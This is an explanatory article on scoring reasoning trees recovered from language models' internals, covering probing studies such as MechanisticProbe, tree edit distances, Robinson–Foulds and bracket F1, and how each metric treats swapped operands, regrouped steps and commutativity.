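# When two reasoning trees count as the same: reordering, regrouping and independent subgoals in structural scoring

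## How reasoning trees are recovered from a model and why one reference tree is not enough

A reasoning tree shows how an answer depends on the facts behind it. The leaves are the given facts or numbers, each inner node is a step that combines the results below it, and the root is the answer. For example, someone adding 2, 3 and 4 might first add 2 and 3 to get 5, then add 4. The tree for this has two inner nodes, one for each addition. The value an inner node produces, such as the 5, is called a partial result.

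A language model that answers a multi-step question with one word leaves no written steps to check. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained AI models, look for traces of the steps in the model's internal numbers and build a recovered tree from them. They then compare it with a reference tree, the single tree that their benchmark or study treats as correct. They take a close match as evidence that the model worked the problem out instead of recalling the answer or guessing from surface cues.

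Many problems have several correct trees. To compute 2 + 3 + 4, a model can add 2 and 3 first, for a partial result of 5, or add 3 and 4 first, for a partial result of 7. The total is the same. Writing 3 + 2 instead of 2 + 3 changes only how the tree is drawn. Regrouping and reordering together give twelve different trees for this sum, and a scorer that accepts only an exact copy of one of them marks the other eleven as errors.

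The natural fix is to compare the recovered tree with an equivalence class, the set of all trees that a stated rule counts as the same as the reference tree. The rule must count every tree as the same as itself. If it counts A as the same as B, it must also count B as the same as A, and if it counts A as the same as B and B as the same as C, it must count A as the same as C. Every tree then falls into exactly one class, so the scorer can check whether the recovered tree is in the reference tree's class. The rule is hard to choose because one that is too narrow penalizes a model for a harmless choice, while one that is too wide gives it credit for a procedure quite unlike the one being tested.

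### Layers, attention and probes

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers, such as 12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position after the last layer.

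Information moves between positions through attention. Every layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $t$, and turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{t\to j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

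Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head mixes the value vectors using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. An attention map is the grid of all these weights for one head. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that a bright cell means strong routing from position $j$ into the update at position $t$. If a model combines the fact "Erin is cold" with a rule about cold people, some head presumably has to move information from those sentences, and the maps may show it.

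A probe is a small, separate classifier. Researchers train it to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is needed for the answer, from a model's internal numbers, without changing the model. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, though the model may not use it. Researchers keep probes weak because a powerful one could learn to solve the task by itself.

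### MechanisticProbe

The problem of alternative trees is plain in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li et al., 2023), which introduced a method called MechanisticProbe. The paper used three tasks to study whether language models solve multi-step problems in steps or rely on memorised answers.

In the first task, GPT-2 receives a list of 16 numbers and has to output the k-th smallest. The reference tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the answer as its root. The second task comes from ProofWriter, a dataset of short theories made of facts and if-then rules. LLaMA has to classify a statement as true or false, and the dataset supplies a proof for each question. The third task uses about a thousand middle-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), for which other researchers had already drawn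 up reasoning trees.

LLaMA produces millions of attention weights on a 100-token input, far too many for a simple probe, so Hou and colleagues reduced them. They kept only the attention of the last input token, from which the model predicts its answer, and averaged it over all heads in each layer. For LLaMA, they treated each statement as one unit, averaging over its tokens and taking the maximum over the tokens of the question. They also dropped layers whose attention could be removed with little loss of accuracy. This left one number per remaining layer for each statement, measuring how much attention it received.

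Two classifiers then take these profiles as input. The first predicts whether a statement is useful for the answer. The second predicts each useful statement's height in the tree, with the starting facts at height 0, the first rule at height 1, and so on. The trees in these tasks have only one node at each height above 0, so the heights determine the whole tree. Both are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which fit no parameters and label a new profile by a vote among the most similar labelled profiles.

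Hou and colleagues measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of its picks are right) with recall (how many of the right items it picks), averaged over the labels. They then ran the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model, one with no training at all, and rescaled:

$$S=\frac{F1_{\text{model}}-F1_{\text{random}}}{1-F1_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained copy's, and 1 means perfect prediction. For example, with 24 statements in the input, the height classifier reached an F1 of 90.5% on LLaMA and 51.8% on the untrained copy. The rescaled score is therefore (90.5 − 51.8)/(100 − 51.8), or about 80%.

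| Model and task (results from 2023, in %) | Finding the useful statements | Predicting their heights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning, k-th smallest | 6–26 | under 1–21 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning, k-th smallest | 77–94 | 88–98 |
| LLaMA with four worked examples, ProofWriter depth 1, 4 to 24 statements | 9–45 | 78–93 |
| LLaMA after fine-tuning, same problems | 16–48 | 89–96 |
| LLaMA with four worked examples, ARC depth 1 | 97 | 62 |
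| LLaMA with four worked examples, ARC depth 2 | 96 | 53 |

The GPT-2 results are the clearest. Before fine-tuning, the model solved none of the list problems, and little of the tree could be recovered from its attention. After fine-tuning, it solved over 91% of them for every k, and the tree was easy to recover. The tree also appeared across the layers in a plausible order, with the k smallest numbers standing out early and the height score staying low until layer 10 of 12.

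Hou and colleagues also tested whether the attention affects the answer. They ranked GPT-2's heads by how sharply each focuses on numbers of a particular size. Removing the most size-selective 10% hurt accuracy badly, while removing 40% of the heads that track position in the list had little effect. For LLaMA on ProofWriter, accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the height score but only 0.27 with the score for finding useful statements.

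LLaMA's results are harder to interpret. On ProofWriter, the probe could barely find the useful statements once there were many useless ones. On ARC, it found nearly all of them, although the model answered only about 56% of the depth-1 questions correctly. Averaging over all the heads in a layer may account for some of this, because it mixes heads that behave very differently. Hou and colleagues list this averaging among their limitations. In the more recent Qwen3-8B, *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) identifies heads in which a token attends almost entirely to itself. At the other extreme, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a causal effect of over 30% on the choice of rule.

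### Two ways to show that Erin is white

In an appendix, Hou and colleagues work through a ProofWriter problem with a tree of depth 2. Three of its 17 statements matter:

- Erin is cold.
- If someone is cold then they are rough.
- If someone is rough then they are white.

The annotated tree proves that Erin is white by starting from the fact that she is cold, applying one rule to conclude that she is rough, and applying another to conclude that she is white. An equally valid proof first combines the two rules into a new one, "if someone is cold then they are white", and then applies it to Erin. Both proofs use the same three statements, but the intermediate conclusion is "Erin is rough" in the first and a general rule in the second. It's therefore debatable whether this is regrouping in the strict sense in which (a+b)+c equals a+(b+c).

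In the annotated tree, the three statements, in the order above, have heights 0, 1 and 2. In the other tree, as Hou and colleagues write it out, they have heights 2, 0 and 1. No statement has the same height in both, so a score that compares heights directly would find no agreement between the trees, even though both proofs are correct.

A trained probe's score is harder to interpret, and arguably more misleading, because a model can score well without following the annotated route or score badly despite reasoning validly. Suppose LLaMA always joined the rules first. Its attention might then reach the statements in an unexpected order, but consistently across problems. The nearest-neighbour classifier gets its labels from the reference tree, so it would attach the reference heights to this pattern and score well, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the model starts from the fact.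 If LLaMA instead switched between the routes from one problem to the next, the score would drop, and the model would appear to reason badly.

Hou and colleagues acknowledged the ambiguity, writing that "we do not know which one the LM uses". To avoid it, they removed every ProofWriter example with a tree deeper than 1 and every example for which the dataset lists more than one tree.

They put the share of deeper trees at 30%, which agrees with the counts for their cleaned test set (14,868 of 51,182 examples). But 24,270 of the examples they kept have depth 0, where the model only needs to find the right statement, without applying a rule. Of the problems that require at least one rule, the cut removed 55%. Fine-tuned LLaMA could solve the removed problems, with 100% accuracy at depths 2 and 3, so the probe gave no results for problems that the model could do and where there was most to explain.

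What's left of ProofWriter is thin evidence for multi-step reasoning. A tree of depth 1 applies one rule to one or more facts, and that step already gives the answer. There is no partial result to carry into a further step. Predicting heights in such a tree comes down to telling the rule from the facts, which a model's attention might reflect simply because sentences that begin with "if" look different. (When the input held only two statements, the attention of the untrained network was already enough for a perfect F1.)

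The number task also has depth 1. Its tree records which numbers matter, and it is the same whether a model collects the k smallest numbers and takes the largest, or removes the smallest number k−1 times and takes the smallest one left. A tree match alone therefore can't show which procedure the model uses, though the layer-by-layer results favour the first.

Hou and colleagues did report trees of depth 2 for ARC, where the height score was 53%, compared with 62% at depth 1. Perhaps LLaMA sometimes grouped the statements differently from the annotators, or perhaps three possible heights are harder to tell apart than two. We can't tell which from this experiment. The claim that language models "indeed reason mechanistically" is therefore reasonably well supported for a fine-tuned GPT-2 picking numbers from a list, but much less so for chains of deduction.

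### Newer studies and their references

Later papers that cite the result tend to leave out its restriction to shallow trees. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes MechanisticProbe as mechanistic evidence that language models perform multi-step reasoning internally. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in their survey, *Opening the Black Box*, in which lower layers select statements and higher layers carry out the steps. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) do discuss the open question in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*. They point out that people solve the same task by different routes, and that finding a tree inside a model doesn't settle which route the model takes.

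The closest successor, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), brings back the deep ProofWriter problems and replaces trees with directed acyclic graphs, in which one result can feed several later steps. Zhong, He and colleagues append each statement in the reference proof to the problem and read the model's hidden states (its residual-stream vectors) at that statement. Linear probes predict how deep the statement lies in the graph, how far it is from every other statement, and whether a single step links them. From these predictions they rebuild a graph and compute an F1 score over its edges. In Qwen3-14B the match was best in the middle layers, around layer 25. In one worked case, the rebuilt graph at layer 22 contained five of the six reference edges.

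A graph of this kind doesn't record the order of a step's premises or of separate branches, so these harmless differences don't affect it. But each problem has only one reference graph, and the probes cover only the statements in that graph. For Erin, the graph would have a node for "Erin is rough" but none for "cold people are white", so the probes couldn't detect that a model had combined the rules first.

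The other two datasets in the study have the same limit. For the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract a graph from the worked solution supplied with each problem. For the programming problems of TACO, they built the graph from one selected reference program, although a programming problem usually has many correct solutions. They note that several written explanations can correspond to one internal graph, but they don't consider that one problem can have several correct graphs.

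Zhong and colleagues also nudged the hidden states of Qwen3-4B towards the reference graph while the model was writing its answer. On problems it had originally got wrong, correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363 attempts with one nudge, and to 73 with three. This is decent evidence that the probed structure has something to do with the answer, but the comparison was with no nudge. A nudge towards a different valid proof might have helped as much, and testing one would have been more informative about alternative trees.

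*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, from October 2026, also relies on a single reference. The paper studies models that produce text by gradually removing noise, and measures how much each input token contributes to the answer on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of category facts. The reference is one path through the facts, found by breadth-first search. Attribution concentrated on that path well above chance, but about as strongly for wrong answers as for right ones, so matching the path didn't distinguish between them.

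Some researchers largely avoid the problem of multiple valid solutions through their choice of task. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Brinkmann and others of a small transformer that finds paths in a tree, where only one path joins the root to any given node. The model works backwards from the goal, climbing about one level of the tree per layer. The result is clean but provides little evidence about problems with several solutions.

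The recovered graph can depend on how a problem is written, even when its logic stays the same. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) describes a three-layer transformer trained on four-step chains whose premises are number pairs. The experimenters cut one connection at a time and kept those whose removal led to a wrong answer. When the pair (67, 74) came after its neighbours (59, 67) and (74, 42), the remaining connections followed the route predicted by theory. When the pairs were in another order, the connections no longer matched that route. A reference tree that ignores the order of the premises can't account for this difference.

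Other graph-building methods use no reference solution. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) traces how input tokens and internal features contribute to the output at each written reasoning step. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) clusters similar hidden states and connects the clusters in the order the model visits them. Solving two independent subproblems in the opposite order would therefore produce a different graph, even though both orders are valid.

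*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) allows for alternative solutions. It studies two models, Coconut and CODI, that reason by feeding hidden vectors back into themselves in place of written words. Each arithmetic problem had between 1 and 10 correct solutions for comparison, with a median of five. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each hidden vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched backwards from the answer, requiring only that the numbers going into a step appear before its result.

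One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The 30 minutes for crosswords and the 40 for sudokus can be computed in either order, but both must come before the total of 70. When the models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could decode a complete reference solution in up to 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. A list of reference solutions is not an equivalence class, because a valid solution missing from the list counts as a miss. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also devised a method that needs no reference. It generates candidate steps and checks whether the decoded numbers change as they should when the prompt changes. This method found a verified solution for most correct answers and for only a minority of the wrong ones.

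*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) used arithmetic problems with several listed solutions and measured how strongly a model's hidden steps supported each one. On average, the support was spread over three or four solution paths. If this reading of the hidden steps is right, the model may not have followed any single tree, even when the list includes every correct one.

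## What tree metrics charge for a harmless reordering or regrouping

The usual remedy for a scorer that accepts only exact copies of the reference tree is to give partial credit based on the distance between the two trees. A recovered tree that is nearly right then gets nearly full marks. This works only if harmless differences add less distance than real mistakes. Tree edit distance, the best-known metric, can fail this condition, because turning a + b into b + a adds twice as much distance as replacing the plus with a multiplication sign.

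### Ordered tree edit distance

In an ordered tree, the left-to-right order of each node's children counts. The sum a + b is a node labelled + with a as its left child and b as its right child. Bille (2007), in *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings*, gives three operations for editing such a tree:

- Relabel: change the label of a node.
- Delete: remove a node and attach its children to its parent, in the place where the node stood.
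- Insert: the reverse of deletion. A new node goes under an existing one and takes over a consecutive run of its children.

The distance between two trees is the lowest total cost of any sequence of operations that turns one into the other. At unit cost, each operation costs 1, so the distance is the smallest number of edits.

Many sequences do the same job in a different order, so it's easier to look at which nodes survive. A mapping $M$ is a set of pairs, each joining a node of the first tree to the node it becomes in the second. For any two pairs $(v_1,w_1)$ and $(v_2,w_2)$ in $M$, three conditions must hold:

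1. $v_1=v_2$ exactly when $w_1=w_2$, so no node has two partners.
2. $v_1$ is an ancestor of $v_2$ exactly when $w_1$ is an ancestor of $w_2$.
3. $v_1$ is to the left of $v_2$ exactly when $w_1$ is to the left of $w_2$.

Unpaired nodes of the first tree are deletions, and unpaired nodes of the second are insertions. If $r(M)$ is the number of pairs whose labels differ, the distance at unit cost is

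$$d(T_1,T_2)=\min_M\big[\,r(M)+(|T_1|-|M|)+(|T_2|-|M|)\,\big]$$

The third condition makes reordering add heavily to the edit distance. *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing* (Paaßen, 2018) points out that a mapping that reverses the order of two nodes would need a "swap" edit, which the standard set doesn't include.

To compute the distance, an algorithm takes the trees apart from one side. Removing a root leaves a forest, a row of trees, so the recursion works on forests. Let $v$ and $w$ be the rightmost roots of the forests $F$ and $G$. Write $F-v$ for $F$ after the deletion of $v$, $F_v$ for the forest below $v$, and $F-T_v$ for $F$ without $v$ and everything below it. Then

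$$d(F,G)=\min\begin{cases}d(F-v,\,G)+1\\ d(F,\,G-w)+1\\ d(F_v,\,G_w)+d(F-T_v,\,G-T_w)+[v\neq w]\end{cases}$$

where $[v\neq w]$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The distance from a forest to the empty forest is its number of nodes. The three lines delete $v$, insert $w$, and pair $v$ with $w$. Pairing them splits the problem in two, because whatever lies below $v$ can then match only what lies below $w$.

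According to Bille, this form of the recursion is Klein's, but it also underlies the algorithm that Zhang and Shasha published in 1989. Their algorithm fills in a table from the smallest forests upwards and skips those the recursion never reaches. If tree $T_i$ has $L_i$ leaves and depth $D_i$, the running time grows as $|T_1||T_2|\min(L_1,D_1)\min(L_2,D_2)$, which is at worst the fourth power of the tree size. *A Review on the Tree Edit Distance Problem and Related Path-Decomposition Algorithms* (Chen, 2018) traces later improvements within the same scheme, which reduce this to the third power. *Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021) gets below the third power for unit costs. These improvements matter little for reasoning trees with a few dozen nodes, which even the 1989 algorithm handles easily.

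### Swapped operands and wrong operators

If the reference is a + b and the recovered tree is b + a, the recursion matches the two plus signs without an edit and then has to turn the forest (a, b) into (b, a). It can delete b and reinsert it on the left, delete a and reinsert it on the right, or relabel both leaves. Each option takes two edits. One edit isn't enough, because the trees have the same labels and the same size, and any single edit would change one or the other.

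If the recovered tree is a × b, one relabelling corrects it, so the distance is 1. The model with the wrong operation therefore scores better than one with the right operation but swapped operands. Turning a − b into b − a also gives a distance of 2, which is more reasonable because the result changes, but it's the same distance as for the harmless swap.

Changing the edit weights doesn't solve the problem. Weights can vary with the labels, so a scorer could set the weight for relabeling a as b to zero. That would stop the metric from penalizing the swap, but also from penalizing b where a belongs. The weight of an edit depends only on the labels involved, which don't show whether the other operand has moved too.

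Raising the cost of operator errors has a different limit. Bille requires edit costs to obey the triangle inequality, so relabelling + as × can't cost more than deleting the + and inserting a ×. If insertions and deletions cost 1 each, the relabelling can cost at most 2, which only equals the cost of the swap. Going higher requires raising the cost of inserting and deleting operators, which are the edits that regrouping needs.

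The number of edits needed for a swap also grows with the size of the subtrees. Turning (a+b) × (c+d) into (c+d) × (a+b) takes 4 edits, since the shortest repair relabels all four leaves. More generally, swapping two subtrees with the same shape and operators takes $2k$ edits if each has $k$ leaves and no leaf label is repeated. With eight leaves on each side, that's 16 edits, even though the product is unchanged. Swapping a single leaf with a large subtree takes only 2, however, because the leaf can be deleted and reinserted on the other side. The number of edits is never more than twice the number of nodes in the smaller subtree.

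Scorers often divide the distance by the size of the trees so that they can average over problems of different lengths. Dividing by $|T_1|+|T_2|$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, because deleting every node of one tree and inserting every node of the other always works. (Dividing by the size of the larger tree doesn't guarantee this. A chain of six nodes and a root with five children can have at most two nodes paired, so they are at least eight edits apart.)

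Normalisation doesn't change the ranking. For a + b, the normalised distance is 2/6, or 0.33, for the swap and 1/6, or 0.17, for the wrong operator. The gap is wider in larger trees. Swapping the two eight-leaf halves of a 31-node tree gives a normalised distance of 16/62, or 0.26, while one wrong operator anywhere in the tree gives 1/62, or 0.016. The correct calculation therefore has a similarity of 74%, and the incorrect one 98%.

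### Regrouped steps

Regrouping keeps the leaves in order but changes which of them a model combines first. Suppose the reference is the sequential grouping ((a+b)+c)+d and the model adds in balanced pairs, (a+b)+(c+d). Deleting the plus sign that joins a+b to c leaves a root with three children: a+b, c and d. Inserting a new plus sign above c and d then gives the balanced tree, so the two trees are two edits apart.

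If the model works from the right instead, as a+(b+(c+d)), the edit distance is 4. Two edits delete the plus signs below the root, which leaves a root with four leaves, and two more insert new plus signs. For a sum of $n$ terms, this method takes $2(n-2)$ edits, or 12 for eight terms. All three trees give the same total, but the recovered tree can score as badly as one with several wrong operators.

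These distances depend on the cost assigned to each edit operation. In a worked example, Chen sets insertions and deletions at 2 and relabellings at 1. The distance is then still 2 for the swap and 1 for the wrong operator, but 4 and 8 for the two regroupings. A paper that reports a tree edit distance without its edit costs therefore omits important information, especially if the model may have grouped the steps differently.

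### Dropping the order of the children

The obvious fix for swapped operands is to ignore the order of children. Unordered tree edit distance does this by dropping the third condition on mappings and letting an inserted node take over any subset of its parent's children, rather than only a consecutive run. The distance then falls to 0 between a + b and b + a, and between the two versions of (a+b) × (c+d), however large the halves are.

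But the distance between a − b and b − a also falls to 0. If the right step is 7 − 2 and the model computes 2 − 7, it gets −5 instead of 5, yet its structural score is still perfect. The same happens with division, powers, and any rule whose premises play different roles. An unordered tree doesn't record which operand comes first, so no choice of edit costs can restore the distinction.

The unordered distance also counts regrouping as a difference. The balanced version of the four-term sum is still 2 edits from the sequential one, and the right-to-left version is still 4. A scorer that uses this distance would penalize a model for adding in pairs but give full marks to one that reverses the operands of a subtraction.

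The unordered distance is also hard to compute. Bille reports a 1992 result by Zhang, Statman and Shasha that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result holds even for binary trees with only two labels, so it covers trees in which every step has two operands. *Branch Decomposition-Independent Edit Distances for Merge Trees* (2022) explains that no tractable algorithm can even get arbitrarily close to the true distance unless P = NP.

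Exact unordered distances are still practical to compute for small trees. Paaßen (2021), in *An A*-algorithm for the Unordered Tree Edit Distance with Custom Costs*, computed them on a desktop computer with a search that discards partial mappings once they can no longer lead to the lowest total cost. One comparison took roughly 10 milliseconds for molecules with about 9 nodes on average, and between 70 and 550 milliseconds for molecules with about 14 nodes, depending on the search heuristic and the costs. A calculation with seven numbers and two operands per step has 13 nodes, so the exact distance is practical for a typical school arithmetic problem. The worst-case time still grows exponentially, and long proofs could take too long to compare.

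### The constrained distance

For larger trees, researchers often use the constrained edit distance, which Zhang introduced in the 1990s. It requires separate subtrees to map to separate subtrees. Formally, for any three pairs $(v_1,w_1)$, $(v_2,w_2)$ and $(v_3,w_3)$ in the mapping, the lowest common ancestor of $v_1$ and $v_2$ lies above $v_3$ exactly when the lowest common ancestor of $w_1$ and $w_2$ lies above $w_3$. This rules out enough mappings that the unordered version can be computed in polynomial time. When no node has more than a few children, the running time grows as the product of the two tree sizes.

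Paaßen illustrates the difference with a small pair of trees. In one, the root a has two children, b and e, and b has the children c and d. In the other, the root a has the three children e, d and c. The unordered distance is 1, because deleting b is enough. The constrained distance is 3. A constrained mapping can't match all three of c, d and e, because c and d form a group apart from e in only one of the trees, so the shortest edit is to delete b and e and then reinsert e. The ordered distance is also 3, because after b is deleted, two leaves are in the wrong order and have to be relabeled.

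This constraint preserves grouping, so it is a poor choice for reasoning trees with associative steps. In ((a+b)+c)+d, the model combines a with c before adding d. In (a+b)+(c+d), it combines c with d first. No constrained mapping can keep a, c and d all in place, so the shortest edit sequence deletes c and the plus sign above it, then inserts both again next to d. That makes the distance 4, twice the general distance. The right-to-left version is also at distance 4, so the constrained distance no longer separates a small regrouping from a complete one.

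Paaßen also used all three distances to predict chemical properties from a molecule's nearest neighbours, and they did about equally well. On the larger molecules, with each edit counted as 1, the average errors were 1.33 for the unordered distance, 1.31 for the constrained and 1.36 for the ordered, and errors varied far more between test rounds than between distances. This is somewhat reassuring for similarity search, where a distorted distance may hardly change which neighbours are closest, but it is little help to a study that compares each recovered tree with a single reference and reports the distance itself.

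### Comparing the leaves under each node

Other metrics leave edits aside and compare which leaves each inner node covers. In ((a+b)+c)+d, the inner nodes cover {a,b}, {a,b,c} and {a,b,c,d}. Biologists call such sets clades and use them to compare evolutionary trees. The Robinson–Foulds distance counts the clades that appear in only one of the two trees:

$$RF(T_1,T_2)=|C_1\setminus C_2|+|C_2\setminus C_1|$$

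where $C_i$ is the set of clades of tree $T_i$. Briand, Dessimoz and colleagues (2022), in *A Linear Time Solution to the Labeled Robinson–Foulds Distance Problem*, call it the most widely used distance for trees without edge lengths, partly because a computer can find it in time proportional to the tree size.

Bracket F1, a standard score for sentence parsers, rests on the same idea. Each inner node gives a bracket around the words it covers, and the score combines precision and recall over these brackets. If the brackets are leaf sets, the score is a rescaled Robinson–Foulds distance:

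$$F1=1-\frac{RF(T_1,T_2)}{|C_1|+|C_2|}$$

Parser evaluations usually record a bracket by its start and end positions in the sentence. For reasoning trees, recording the set of leaves it covers is safer, because a step may combine facts from distant parts of the problem. Counting positions along the drawn tree would also reintroduce the penalty for swapped operands, since b+c covers positions 2 and 3 in a+(b+c) but positions 1 and 2 in (b+c)+a.

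When brackets are compared by their leaf sets, swapping operands doesn't change the score, whether the step is an addition or a subtraction, but regrouping lowers it. The balanced version of the four-term sum shares two of its three brackets with the sequential version, for an F1 of 67%. The right-to-left version shares only the bracket around the whole sum, for an F1 of 33%. With eight terms, the balanced tree shares three of seven brackets with the sequential one, so a model that makes no mistakes can score 43%.

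These low scores are reasonable if the aim is to check whether a model passes through particular intermediate values. In a sum, the leaves under a node determine its partial result, so the Robinson–Foulds distance counts the partial results that one tree produces and the other doesn't, apart from numerical coincidences. It doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

The count can also rise sharply after a small change, a weakness that Briand and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the reference adds ten numbers from left to right, and the model does the same but adds the first number last. The two trees share no bracket except the one around the whole sum, so the Robinson–Foulds distance is 16, the maximum for two binary trees with ten leaves. The ordered edit distance is at most 4, because we can turn one tree into the other by deleting the first number and the plus sign above it, then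 inserting both at the top.

Comparing only leaf sets ignores operators, so a × b in place of a + b gets a perfect score. Briand and colleagues compare evolutionary trees with labelled inner nodes by adding an edit that changes one of those labels. With this edit, a wrong operator adds 1 to the distance, which can still be computed in linear time. An earlier variant, in *A generalized Robinson-Foulds distance for labeled trees*, lets two neighbouring nodes merge only if their labels agree. Briand and colleagues found this variant much harder to compute and could offer only a heuristic.

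Both versions assume that the two trees have the same leaves, each appearing once. Evolutionary trees for one set of genes meet this condition easily, but a recovered reasoning tree may omit a fact or include an irrelevant one. A number that appears twice in a problem needs a separate tag for each appearance. Bracket F1 still gives a value when the leaves differ, though one missing fact changes every bracket that should contain it.

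### Comparing heights

Height scores, like the one in MechanisticProbe, record only the level at which each item enters the reasoning. For arithmetic, we can give each number the height of the step that first uses it. In ((a+b)+c)+d, a and b enter at height 1, c at 2 and d at 3. In the balanced version, (a+b)+(c+d), all four enter at height 1, so two of the four heights match those in the first tree. In a+(b+(c+d)), the heights are 3, 2, 1 and 1, and none match the first tree.

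Swapping operands doesn't change the heights, but neither do some serious mistakes. In both (a×b)+(c×d) and (a×c)+(b×d), every number enters at height 1, so the two expressions get the same height score. But if a, b, c and d are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first gives 26 and the second gives 23. The trees in Hou and colleagues' study had no parallel steps like these, but when a tree does branch, heights are too coarse to identify its structure.

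### Solving order

A tree normally records which results a step needs, not when the model computed them, so solving two independent subgoals in a different order leaves the tree unchanged. However, the order can still affect the tree through the method used to build it. For example, in the problem about Carmen's puzzles, (3×10)+(8×5), a recovery method might put whichever product the model computes first on the left. The tree for a model that starts with the sudokus would then be 4 edits from the reference under the ordered distance. Similarly, if a method assigns heights based on the layer in which a partial result appears, delaying one branch changes its heights.

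The table shows how each difference is treated at unit cost. The two regrouping costs are for the balanced and the right-to-left versions of ((a+b)+c)+d.

| Metric | Ignores operand order? | Ignores grouping? | Ignores solving order? | Detects × in place of +? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered edit distance | No: b+a for a+b costs 2 | No: 2 and 4 | Only if the left-to-right order doesn't record it | Yes, cost 1 |
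| Unordered edit distance | Yes, even for subtraction | No: 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes, cost 1 |
| Constrained unordered distance | Yes, even for subtraction | No: 4 and 4 | Yes | Yes, cost 1 |
| Robinson–Foulds | Yes, even for subtraction | No: 2 and 4 | Yes | No |
| Bracket F1 on leaf sets | Yes, even for subtraction | No: F1 of 67% and 33% | Yes | No |
| Labelled Robinson–Foulds | Yes, even for subtraction | No: 2 and 4 | Yes | Yes, cost 1 |
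| Heights | Yes, even for subtraction | No: 2 and 0 of 4 heights agree | Only if heights come from the tree and not from timing | No |

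## Commutativity: swapping the operands of a step

An operation is commutative if swapping its two operands never changes the result, so $x * y = y * x$ for every $x$ and $y$. Addition, multiplication and joining two facts with "and" are commutative, but subtraction, division and "if … then" are not.

We build an equivalence class from this law by starting with the reference tree and allowing a swap at any inner node whose operation is commutative. Swapping a node's operands twice restores their order, so swaps can turn any tree in the class into any other. The tree for (a+b) × (c+d) has three commutative nodes, each with two possible orders, which gives eight trees. In general, a tree with $k$ commutative nodes and no repeated leaves has a class of $2^k$ trees. A sum of eight different numbers has seven plus signs, so its class has 128 trees.

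Swaps don't affect the grouping, so the twelve trees for 2 + 3 + 4 fall into three classes of four, depending on which two numbers the model adds first.

Repeated leaves make the class smaller, because swapping two identical operands gives the same tree again. Let $L$ and $R$ be the subtrees on either side of the root, and let a single leaf count as one tree. The number of trees in the class is then

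$$N(T)=\begin{cases}N(L)\,N(R) & \text{if the root isn't commutative, or } L \text{ and } R \text{ are equivalent}\\ 2\,N(L)\,N(R) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $s$ of the $k$ commutative nodes have equivalent subtrees on both sides, the class has $2^{k-s}$ trees. For (a+b) × (a+b), swapping the two halves produces no new tree, so the class has four trees instead of eight. *Some Distributions on Finite Rooted Binary Trees* (2017) derives the same count for trees without labels, where a node with two identical sides is called a symmetry node. In a reasoning tree, the two sides must also have matching numbers and operators. If the scorer tags each appearance of a number separately, the leaves are distinct and the class keeps its full size of $2^k$.

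### What a swap leaves unchanged

Swapping the operands of a commutative step doesn't change any partial result. The inner nodes produce 7 and 14 in both 2 × (3+4) and (4+3) × 2. This holds for trees of any size, because the swapped step still produces the same value and every later step therefore receives the same inputs.

No probe for partial results can therefore detect a swap, because a probe for the 7 in a model's hidden states has the same target under both trees. An interchange intervention can't detect one either. If researchers replace the internal state that represents 7 with one that represents 9, the answer should change to 18 under both trees.

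A probe might still detect each number's position in the prompt, but that position is a fact about the input, and some networks discard it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks that add numbers modulo a prime by averaging the vectors of the two operands, $(E_a+E_b)/2$. The average is the same in either order, so after averaging the network has no left or right operand. Any left-to-right order in a tree recovered from such a network comes from the method that draws the tree.

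Models have to learn this symmetry, though it seems fairly easy to learn. *Grokking* (2022) reports that small transformers tend to need less training data for symmetric operations such as x + y than for closely related asymmetric ones such as x − y. This may be because a transformer can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring position. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), a model failed to generalize commutativity from 3,000 training examples but exceeded 99% test accuracy with somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000.

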